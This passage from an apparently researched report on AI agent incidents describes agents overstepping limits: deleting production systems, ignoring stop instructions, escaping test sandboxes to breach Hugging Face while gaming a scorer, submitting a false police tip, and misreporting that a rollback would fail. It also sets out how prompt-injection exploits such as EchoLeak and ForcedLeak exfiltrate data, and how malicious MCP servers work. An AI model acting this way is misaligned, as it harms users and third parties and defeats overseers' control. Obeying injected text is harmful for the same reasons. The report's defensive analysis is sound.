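4. The agent could not finish deleting the duplicates individually. It announced that it would run terraform destroy, which removes everything in the state file. Grigorev thought it logical for Terraform to remove what Terraform had made, and let it go ahead.

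The state file now listed the live course platform. The command removed the platform's database, network, servers and load balancers, which distribute traffic between servers. Grigorev found out when he checked the platform and it was down.

The database's automated snapshots were gone too. He upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his cloud bill, and AWS staff found a snapshot that he could not see from his account. About 24 hours after the deletion, they restored the data, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

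Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The missing state file explains the duplicates, but by Grigorev's account the live platform was in danger only after the old file arrived. He says the incident was his own fault because he delegated commands he should have reviewed.

### Amazon's Kiro

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025 to a system that AWS customers use. The article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, cites four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". PC Gamer quotes one source saying that the engineers let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but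 entirely foreseeable".

Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. The Decoder reports that Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the involvement of AI tools was "a coincidence". Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless its user changes that setting, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

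These accounts can be reconciled, because the role explains why the deletion was possible and the agent's choice would explain why it happened. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage, but that person would still have had to decide that deleting the environment was a good way to solve the problem. In its statement, Amazon called the interruption brief but did not give its length or address the reported decision to delete the environment.

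The number of incidents is also disputed. The newspaper counted at least two outages. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", while The Decoder reports that Amazon says the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Neither side has published the task, the command or a log, so this is the least certain of the six reconstructions.

### An inbox and a lost instruction

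The OpenClaw assistant that lost an instruction when it compacted its context belonged to Summer Yue, director of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026, after weeks of successful trials on a small test inbox, she connected the assistant to her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

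Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's explanation and describes her screenshots of the conversation. The agent ran commands to find and delete batches of mail. One command, labelled a "nuclear option", covered everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent from her phone what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, without effect. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and, as HackerNoon describes, killed its processes.

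TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, whereas Fortune (2026) reports that it deleted the entire inbox. The smaller figure is more consistent with Yue having interrupted the agent. The command in the screenshots moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so Yue could probably have retrieved them.

Yue blamed the compaction on the size of her real inbox. She was less certain why the agent then acted so boldly. She had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but told another user she might have missed something, according to Windows Central. Compaction does not explain why the new messages had no effect. The program may have held them until the current run ended, in which case the model did not process them while it was deleting mail.

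### A stranger's place on a gym waitlist

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an AI assistant had removed a stranger from the waitlist for a gym class. The AI Incident Database's entry *Andrew Bird* dates the event to 30 April. Bird, who lives in Melbourne, was running OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 and wanted a place in a pilates class that was often overbooked.

The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* recounts how the agent discovered that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird was fourth on one waitlist and asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had tested a cancellation on the person in first place, that this had worked, and that Bird was now third.

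The gym's booking software checked whether users were acting for themselves when they made a reservation or joined a waitlist, but not when they cancelled. The agent could therefore remove a stranger but not put them back, and when Bird told it to undo the change, the software blocked it. The stranger could only rejoin at the end of the queue, and nobody appears to have told them. Bird had the agent report the flaw to the software's provider.

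Accounts differ on the order of events. The Next Web puts the cancellation before Bird's question about the waitlist, which would mean the agent tried a destructive action that nobody had asked for. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts it after, which would mean the agent was pursuing a request that had no legitimate solution. A notice by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes the removal as achieving what the user had requested in a way he had not explicitly approved. The agent's message about the test fits either order, so it doesn't settle the question.

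The evidence for the whole case is also weaker than for the deletions at SaaStr or PocketOS, where the vendor or host confirmed what happened. It comes from Bird's account and the messages he shared. The booking company told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters, and Bird has since deleted his blog post about the incident.

### Faults the cases share

| Case | Wrong target? | Confirmation before the harmful step | Source of the access | Backups or undo | Rule in text |
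|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, live database | None enforced | Database shared with the live application | Rollback worked | Code freeze |
| PocketOS | Yes, production volume | None in the API | Account-wide token in an unrelated file | Customer's backups unavailable, host's copy survived | Ban on destructive commands |
| DataTalks.Club | Yes, live platform | Automatic approval | Owner's cloud access | Snapshots deleted, host's copy survived | Delete only duplicates |
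| Kiro | Unknown | On by default, reportedly not used | Misconfigured role | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenClaw | No | Requested in the prompt only | Access to the real mailbox | Probably the trash folder | Wait for approval |
| Gym booking | No | None | Missing check in the gym's software | None | None known |

In three cases, the agent was wrong about what it was acting on, and the separation between test and live systems had failed. A check on the target could have caught these mistakes. It would not have helped Yue, whose agent acted on the right inbox, or the stranger at the gym, whose booking an agent knowingly cancelled. Those two cases needed a limit on the action itself.

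The DataTalks.Club case shows how requiring a person's confirmation can fail as a limit on agents. Grigorev read the agent's announcement of a cleaner and simpler deletion, found the reasoning plausible and did not intervene. His timeline mentions automatic approval, an option that skips Terraform's usual request for confirmation. A list of the resources to be deleted, including the course database, would have given him a much better chance of stopping the deletion than the announcement did.

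In the PocketOS case, nobody gave the agent the Railway token, but the agent could use it because it was in a file the agent could read. A company therefore has to count any credentials an agent can read as part of the agent's authority. Limiting the credentials it gives the agent achieves little if the same computer stores others in plain text. Bird's agent, by contrast, got its extra authority from a fault in somebody else's software, which neither he nor OpenClaw's developers could have listed beforehand.

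The recoveries depended on copies that survived the agent's actions. Crane did not know Railway kept a copy elsewhere, and Grigorev could not see the snapshot that AWS found. Both had assumed their ordinary backups would protect them, but the command that deleted the data also deleted or hid those backups. Lemkin had a working rollback function but nearly failed to use it because he believed the agent when it said rollback would not work.

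Written rules failed in three ways. Replit's agent changed the database even though its instructions included the freeze. Yue's instruction dropped out of the prompt. At PocketOS, the rule that the agent later quoted banned destructive commands in git, which tracks versions of code, but read literally, it did not cover storage volumes. Crane concludes that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the systems that carry out the requests have to enforce the limits.

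Most of this supports designing security in from the start, because engineers knew the risks of shared databases, overly broad credentials and backups stored beside the original long before agents existed. The gym case gives Grossman some support, since Bird's assistant caused harm in a way its makers had no particular reason to foresee. Even there, the check missing from the booking software was a kind of mistake familiar to its developers.

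### What a single case can show about cause

A case report is good evidence that something was possible. The PocketOS deletion shows that an agent working on a staging task could destroy a production database with one request. Case reports can also support some claims about prevention. The PocketOS request would have failed without a token that permitted it, and a separate development database would have protected SaaStr's records from its agent's command. These conclusions follow from how access works and don't depend on why the model acted as it did.

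Claims about the model's behaviour are much weaker. Wang and colleagues point out that a deletion can come from a careless model, too much authority or a misunderstood task, and that each needs a different fix. One event cannot show how often the same agent would repeat the mistake, or whether another model would have avoided it. Finding out takes repeated runs with and without the suspected hazard, which Wang and colleagues later did for the Replit case.

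The agents' own explanations do not fill this gap. Crane presents his agent's reply as a confession, and several reports repeat the Replit agent's statement that it panicked. A model writes such text after the event, often in reply to an angry user, and has no reliable record of why it chose an earlier action. Investigators can use a log to confirm which command an agent ran, but not to confirm that it panicked. The Replit agent rated the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100 when Lemkin asked, Tom's Hardware reports, but the data turned out to be recoverable.

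The reports also need checking. Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with the most detailed sources they could find and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name. Two records conflicted with their sources. One concerned a headline that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

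First-hand accounts can also be biased. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he wrote, Abdelwahab's post also promotes Railway's tools for agents, and Amazon sells Kiro. Statements are most credible when they go against the speaker's interest, such as Masad's confirmation that Replit's agent deleted production data and Abdelwahab's concession about how Railway issued tokens. Grigorev's account is the most useful of the six in this respect, because he had little to gain from describing the warnings he ignored.

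## Case reports: agents that exposed data or entered outside systems without an attacker

No person intended the disclosures and intrusions described here, and in some of them the agent used access it legitimately had. The largest involved AI developers' own agents during tests, not products that customers were using. People usually notice a deleted database within hours because something stops working, but if an agent copies one to the wrong place, everything keeps running and the owner may not find out for months, if ever.

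### Disclosure during ordinary work

Coding agents pushed internal screenshots to public repositories using employees' accounts. The employees were presumably allowed to view the screenshots, and their accounts were allowed to upload files to the repositories. The harm came from combining the two permissions. A code-hosting site checks whether an account may write to a repository, but it cannot detect that an image was meant to stay inside the company.

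A company could give the agent an account that cannot write to anything public, although this would prevent legitimate work on open-source code. Data-flow tracking is more precise. It records where each piece of data came from and blocks uses that are not allowed for data from that source. The agent could then publish its code but not the screenshot.

Sometimes an agent discloses a file just by reading it. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that leaked live passwords during a routine code review. When it could not find its configuration file, it read all the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs look up when they run. It had repeatedly read entire configuration files over 10 sessions, and the leaked secrets included production passwords and human-resources tokens.

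A code reviewer has good reason to check which settings a program expects, but configuration files often list passwords next to the setting names. When an agent reads such a file, its program adds the contents to the prompt, which usually goes to the model provider's servers and may also stay in a log. Unlike a person, an agent can therefore disclose a password just by reading the file. The assistant needed only the names of the settings, so a tool-layer check could have removed the values before they entered the prompt and still let it do its job.

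The repetition over 10 sessions is also easy to explain, because a warning given in one session has no effect on the next unless the program stores it. The evidence for this case is fairly weak, however. It includes the assistant's confession, and the article carries a tag for NordLayer AI Scout, a commercial product, so the story may come from a vendor.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have been isolated from the internet got online and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, but without all the safeguards of the commercial version.

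OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They gained full control of at least one machine, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for cloud accounts, a private network and the company's messaging platform. They also disclosed some private evaluation data by copying it into a public dataset. Outside Hugging Face, the agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and used somebody's account at a company that OpenAI does not name.

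OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the two organisations identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

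Although the agents attacked Hugging Face, this counts as a no-attacker incident because no person was trying to misuse them. The agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. The agents entered Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the intrusion could not improve their scores.

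OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.
- **4 to 7 July:** The agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests, but the people in charge of the response did not understand the significance of the message board.
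- **8 July:** Agents were on the internet again.

The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems began on 11 July. Hugging Face detected it and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's investigators did not discover the company's connection to the intrusion until 20 July, after a 19 July alert about OpenAI's internal systems led them to it.

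Forlini concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because it failed to warn the researchers running the test. The June alert points to a second problem, since staff had evidence of improper activity two weeks before the intrusion and let the run continue. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* also lists a New York Times report that two employees had warned top executives months earlier. OpenAI says the safeguards it uses in production would have recognised the activity as unsafe.

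This case complicates the argument that security has to be part of the design. OpenAI had put a limit outside the model before the test began, but the limit failed partly because the software enforcing it had unknown flaws. Grossman's objection implies that such failures will occur. Old faults also contributed, such as users leaving 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in public.

### ChatGPT users' images

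The AI Incident Database links the Hugging Face entry to another from September 2026 about OpenAI's agents, which reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside hosts in 53 instances. That figure is a count of instances, not of the people whose images were involved. OpenAI's assurance that its customers' data was not affected applies only to the Hugging Face incident, not to its agents' behaviour in general.

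An agent that handles users' images and can upload files to outside sites has two of the three elements of Willison's lethal trifecta. It can leak the images even without the third, exposure to untrusted content. Blocking its access to outside hosts protects against both these leaks and theft by an attacker.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude entered the real systems of three organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt told Claude it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding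 between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

The open connection was a hazard like the shared database in the Replit case, since it turned an exercise into a real attack. The consequences differed:

- Four runs took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considers this the most serious impact.
- One run published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour. It ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.
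- One run scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application.

Anthropic attributes these incidents more to faulty operations than to the model. It says that checking every internet connection beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The model's behaviour also mattered. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and continued anyway, whereas a newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warns against drawing much from this difference, because the runs were not a controlled comparison.

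Anthropic found all three incidents on 24 July, though the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed them. Anthropic's search had also missed some runs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, but found no other case as severe.

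Incidents also occurred when testers had opened the connection deliberately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's first search had found about four such runs in every 100,000, but the two rates are not comparable because the tests and models differed. The UK result still shows that a correct description of the network does not by itself keep an agent within its task. A list of permitted destinations, enforced outside the model, would have been a stronger limit.

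### Real websites and government forms

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, described four kinds of incident that did not involve hacking exercises. Claude had run commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and did not name the organisations.

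On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was about the homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model said it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description.

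The police's spam filter caught the tip, so investigators never received it. The filter did more to limit the impact than any of Anthropic's safeguards. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Claude's instructions for this task prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. The rule at PocketOS had a similar gap. Code that blocked every form submission would have prevented the tip even if nobody had thought of police websites.

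Press reports give details of two further cases. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* (Kanchwala) reports that Claude obtained total vote counts from Georgia that are normally sold, but did not access or change any voter registration records. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August after their practice environments failed to load. Anthropic mentioned sensitive forms and federal websites, which is consistent with this trade site's account but does not confirm the number of applications or the agency. If the account is right, blocking the agents' access to the live site would have made the practice environments' failure harmless.

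Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the intrusions it reported in July, which is plausible because those safeguards target misuse such as cyberattacks. They seem much less likely to have caught the tip, which looks like any other message from a member of the public. A customer's browser agent could make the same mistake.

### The notice from India

In a notice dated 15 October 2026 in its *Advisories*, India's national computer emergency response team (CERT-In) reported that several AI model providers had told it their agents had entered live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation. The agents read business records that included personal data and confidential material. None of the organisations had detected this, and in every case the provider found it in an internal review. Providers may also have described some of these incidents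 publicly, so adding up the reports could count an event twice.

CERT-In calls the underlying weaknesses "conventional". Organisations had left credentials in public code repositories or application settings, or had given cloud roles too many permissions. Agents also found and reused the same exposed credential in separate operations, so a leaked credential remains a danger until its owner replaces it.

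The PocketOS agent could use a token stored in a file it could read. Similarly, an agent with an open internet connection can use any working credential that someone has left in a public place. Operators cannot list all of these credentials in advance, but they can restrict where the agent connects. The agents in these cases were being tested, but the systems they entered were live and belonged to people who had not agreed to take part. A released agent with the same connection could reach the same exposed records.

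### How long detection took

| Incident | Began | Developer found it | First to notice | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | Hugging Face | Monitoring of test runs, action on earlier alerts |
| Anthropic's first three intrusions | April 2026 at the earliest | 24 July | Anthropic | Check that test machines were offline |
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | January 2026 | August | Anthropic | Check that test machines were offline |
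| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July 2026 | Within about two months | Anthropic | Block on submitting forms |

Hugging Face was the only victim in the table known to have detected an intrusion without being told. Its attackers were numerous and active for days, whereas a single agent that logs in with a valid credential and reads some records looks much like an authorised user. An organisation is more likely to detect such an agent if it watches for unusual use of valid credentials, such as a test account that starts reading customer records.

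The developers were better placed to find such cases because they had transcripts of what their agents did, often including the model's reasoning. Even so, Anthropic took about seven months to find its oldest case, and it began looking only after another company's incident became public. A business that uses agents without keeping full logs could not search this way. Data disclosures are therefore probably more under-reported than deletions, which people notice without searching.

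## Case reports: agents steered by attackers

An attacker can misuse somebody else's agent in two main ways. They can put a prompt injection where an agent with access to private data will read it, such as in an email, or they can get the user to install a hostile component, such as an MCP server that secretly copies whatever passes through it. Hostile components account for fewer public cases than prompt injection, but at least one stole real users' email.

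### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's material. When an employee asks something, Copilot searches for related text and adds it to the prompt along with the question. The search covers sources including the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). Although only employees can put questions to Copilot, anyone can email an employee, so a stranger's text can end up in the same prompt as confidential documents.

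Ravia's research group, Aim Labs, found a way to exploit this in January 2025. The flaw, EchoLeak, has the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace how the data moved:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that contains instructions, and it sits in the mailbox.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. The search retrieves the email together with internal material, and both enter the prompt.
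3. The model follows the instructions in the email. It picks out sensitive information from the prompt and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically, and this request carries the information to the attacker's server.

The attacker could get only what was in the prompt at that moment. According to Ravia, this included the conversation so far, everything the search had retrieved, and background details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The employee's question therefore determined which documents were at risk. For example, a question about a planned merger would have exposed documents about the merger. The attacker did not have to guess the question, because Copilot retrieved the demonstration email for questions on various topics.

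EchoLeak is called a zero-click attack because the victim did not have to click on anything in the email or in Copilot's answer. Kumar and colleagues point out that the victim did have to use Copilot. They still count such cases as actions by the agent, because the system makes the harmful request without a person choosing it.

Microsoft had safeguards at several of these steps. A classifier trained to recognise injected instructions screened incoming text, but it missed the email because the instructions read like an ordinary request to the employee. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but did not recognise every way of writing one. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it as a source, so the employee would have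 seen nothing odd except perhaps a broken image.

The classifier and the link filter were added layers that looked for certain forms of text, and different wording got past them. The list of approved domains was an architectural control, since the browser enforced it whatever the model wrote. It failed because one approved service could forward requests to any other site. Claude Code's exemption for the ping command was a similar mistake. A limit outside the model has to account for what each permitted destination or command can do.

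Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that borrows a more powerful program's access, which makes Copilot a confused deputy. He writes that, to his group's knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. Reddy and Gujral suggest keeping outsiders' email separate from internal documents in the prompt. Leaving outsiders' email out of the prompt would stop the attack at its second step, but Copilot could no longer compare a customer's message with the contract it refers to.

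Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a customer. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public announcement, and told Aim Labs that no customers were affected. That statement deserves some weight because Microsoft ran both Copilot and the Teams service and was well placed to look for suspicious requests.

Some descriptions make EchoLeak sound worse than it was. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. These scores rate what an attacker could do, whether or not anyone has done it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, but although the product was real, there were no real victims. The technique was also not entirely new. Willison's blog entry (2025) describes it as an extended version of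 attacks already seen in a dozen products.

### Similar attacks on other products

ShadowLeak, another 2025 attack that began with an email, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail account. Hidden instructions told the agent to find sensitive mail and visit a web address containing it. Copilot's leak went through the employee's browser, whereas Deep Research made the request from OpenAI's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a company monitoring its own browsers and computers could miss the theft. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

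The ForcedLeak vulnerability affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with customer records. The attacker's text came in through a public web form where potential customers leave their details, and stayed in the database until an employee asked the agent about that entry. The form exists to collect text from strangers, so a company would find it harder to distrust that text than to distrust email from strangers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* lists contact details, sales plans and internal communications among the data at risk.

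As with EchoLeak, the data could leave in a request for an image. Salesforce allowed images only from trusted domains, but the registration of one of these domains had expired. Willison explains in *ForcedLeak* that the researchers registered it and received the leaked data in their server logs. The list of trusted domains was presumably safe until the domain lapsed. Hardy's compiler had also gone wrong because of a change elsewhere rather than an error in the original code. The security company Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). The leak was a demonstration, and Salesforce's statement to Infosecurity Magazine mentions no customer losses.

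Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that can expose private data without sending it outside GitHub. A developer has a public repository and a private one, and connects an agent to both through GitHub's official MCP server. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, in the public repository. When the developer asks the agent to look through the open issues, it reads one with injected instructions, fetches private data and publishes it in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can read.

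The researchers tried this with Claude 4 Opus on a test account they had set up. The agent revealed the names of private repositories, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Every tool worked as intended, and the MCP server's code had no flaw. A list of approved websites would not have prevented the leak, because publishing on GitHub was part of the agent's job.

Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session, and it sells software that enforces such rules. This simple form of data-flow control would have stopped the leak, but it would also prevent an agent from updating two related projects together. A user who checked every tool call could also have stopped the leak. Claude Desktop, the program in the demonstration, asks for this confirmation by default, but DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that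 the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow". GitHub (2025) has since acknowledged that public content can trick agents into pasting credentials into tool calls. It now scans for credentials, but this would not catch other private information, such as a salary.

Browser agents are more exposed, because any web page can contain an injection and the agent can act on sites where its user is logged in. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib examined Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI agent. They explained that Comet passed part of a page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions (quoted in Willison, 2025). In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of a page that contained a hostile Reddit comment. The agent fetched a one-time passcode from the user's Gmail and posted it in a reply, according to Beebom's *Perplexity’s Comet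 AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions*. Websites use such codes to confirm logins, so an attacker who reads one in time may be able to get into the account.

Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and is developing its own agent, but Perplexity's response suggests that the flaw was real. According to ToolsLib, Perplexity introduced a fix two days after the report of 25 July 2025, but the fix was incomplete, and the protection was still incomplete when Brave published its findings on 20 August. Sahib later wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that further disclosures showed a problem across the industry. The Comet case was a demonstration with no known victim.

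| Case | Source of the hostile text | What the agent could read | How data could leave | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Retrieved mail, files and chats | Request for an image | None |
| ShadowLeak | Email | Gmail inbox | Web address visited by the agent | None |
| ForcedLeak | Public web form | Customer records | Request for an image from a lapsed domain | None |
| GitHub MCP | Public issue | Private repositories | Public pull request | None |
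| Comet | Reddit comment | Gmail inbox | Reply to the comment | None |

Every agent in the table had all three elements of Willison's lethal trifecta. The routes by which data could leave included a pull request and a public comment, as well as the images and links he warns about. A designer who keeps private data out of any session that reads strangers' text does not have to find every route, but the agent can then no longer do some of the things people bought it for.

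### A mail tool that copied every message

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. In September 2025, someone copied the code of its MCP server and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Postmark says it had nothing to do with this package and had not published its own server on npm.

The package's first 15 versions did what they were supposed to do. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address belonging to the developer. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a database of faulty and malicious open-source software, confirms the change.

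In this attack, a user asked the agent to send a message, and the model chose the right tool and recipient. The component that relayed the message to the mail service added another recipient before passing it on, and the model received an ordinary confirmation that the mail had gone out. The attack did not involve prompt injection, so an injection filter would not have helped, nor would better judgment by the model. Least privilege would not have helped much, because a mail tool needs permission to send mail. A check between the component and the mail service could have blocked the extra recipient by comparing each outgoing message with the agent's request.

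iTnews' *First malicious MCP server for AI found* reports that the malicious code in postmark-mcp appeared two days after the first version. Fifteen clean releases came before it, but two days was too short to establish a track record, although the version number might have suggested one. The dates therefore do not support the account given by Koi, the security company that found the malicious line, which presents the case as a betrayal of long-standing trust. Koi describes developers recommending the package to their teams and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before turning malicious.

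The extent of the harm is also uncertain. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and treated these as 300 organisations. It then assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi calls these figures guesses. The Hacker News (2025) puts the total at 1,643 downloads, including the clean versions. Some people who downloaded the tool may never have used it to send mail.

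Even so, this was an attack on real users. Postmark says the package was stealing their emails, though the victims have not been named and the number of messages is unknown. The developer removed the package from npm after Koi asked about it, but copies already installed kept working, so users had to uninstall the package themselves and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

### Why one approval does not cover later versions

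Users usually approve a component based on its name and what it does at that moment, but its contents can change later under the same name. A program that always installs the newest version would have replaced a clean copy of postmark-mcp with the malicious one without requiring new approval.

Choosing a reputable publisher reduces this risk but does not remove it. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists as malicious three versions of the official MCP server from Postman, a company unrelated to Postmark. They date from November 2025, when attackers altered packages from several genuine publishers in a campaign called Shai-Hulud. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, relays a report that altered copies of LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call language models, were available for three hours and downloaded about 47,000 times, though as with postmark-mcp, the number of downloads is not the number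 of victims.

A component can also change without an update, as the server in the NSA's WhatsApp example did when it switched its tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues recreated a case of this kind and compared two forms of approval. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval depended on the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it depended on a hash of the tool's description, checked at each call. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice it changes if any character of the text changes.

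A hash detects changes only to the data it was computed from. The malicious line in postmark-mcp was in the code, so a hash of the whole package would have detected it, but a hash of the tool's description would not have unless the description also changed. Users cannot compute a package hash for a server on someone else's computer, because the operator can change the code without sending them anything. Keeping an old version also means missing later security fixes, so a company that takes approval seriously has to review each update, including urgent ones.

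Models provide little protection against components their users have chosen. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, untrusted components caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions, depending on the model, more than any other cause. Some of these results are weak evidence about the model's judgment. In two of the replications, the mail server copied every message, so sending any mail counted as harm. In others, the model followed a malicious component's setup steps because the user had asked it to install that component.

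### Attacks outside the laboratory in 2026

By 2026, attackers were using injected instructions outside research demonstrations, but few cases are confirmed. In two campaigns that summer, attackers combined injection with a hostile or altered component, so they did not need to rely on an email or a web page.

On 5 June, attackers used a contributor's compromised account to add files to Microsoft's durabletask code repository. StepSecurity found that the files targeted coding agents and took effect when a developer opened the folder, even if the developer installed no package. One was a rules file for the code editor Cursor, which StepSecurity classes as a prompt injection. Another was a setting that made Claude Code run a command at the start of a session. The program runs such commands itself, so the attackers did not have to fool a model. The files prove that an attack took place, but not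 that an agent followed the injected rules.

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that was still active on 12 August. Attackers used public pull requests on GitHub to distribute an MCP server that offered text formatting and summarising. After three tool calls, the server changed its instructions and told the agent to look for access keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history. This real attack used much the same method that researchers had shown in the WhatsApp demonstration. Distributing the server does not by itself show that anyone lost credentials.

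The broader record also contains little harm from prompt injection. In reports from January 2025 to October 2026, Wang and colleagues found prompt injection in only 2 of 72 incidents with real-world harm. By contrast, it accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on released products. Kumar and colleagues found actual harm in just 2 of the 199 vulnerabilities in their registry that researchers had responsibly disclosed.

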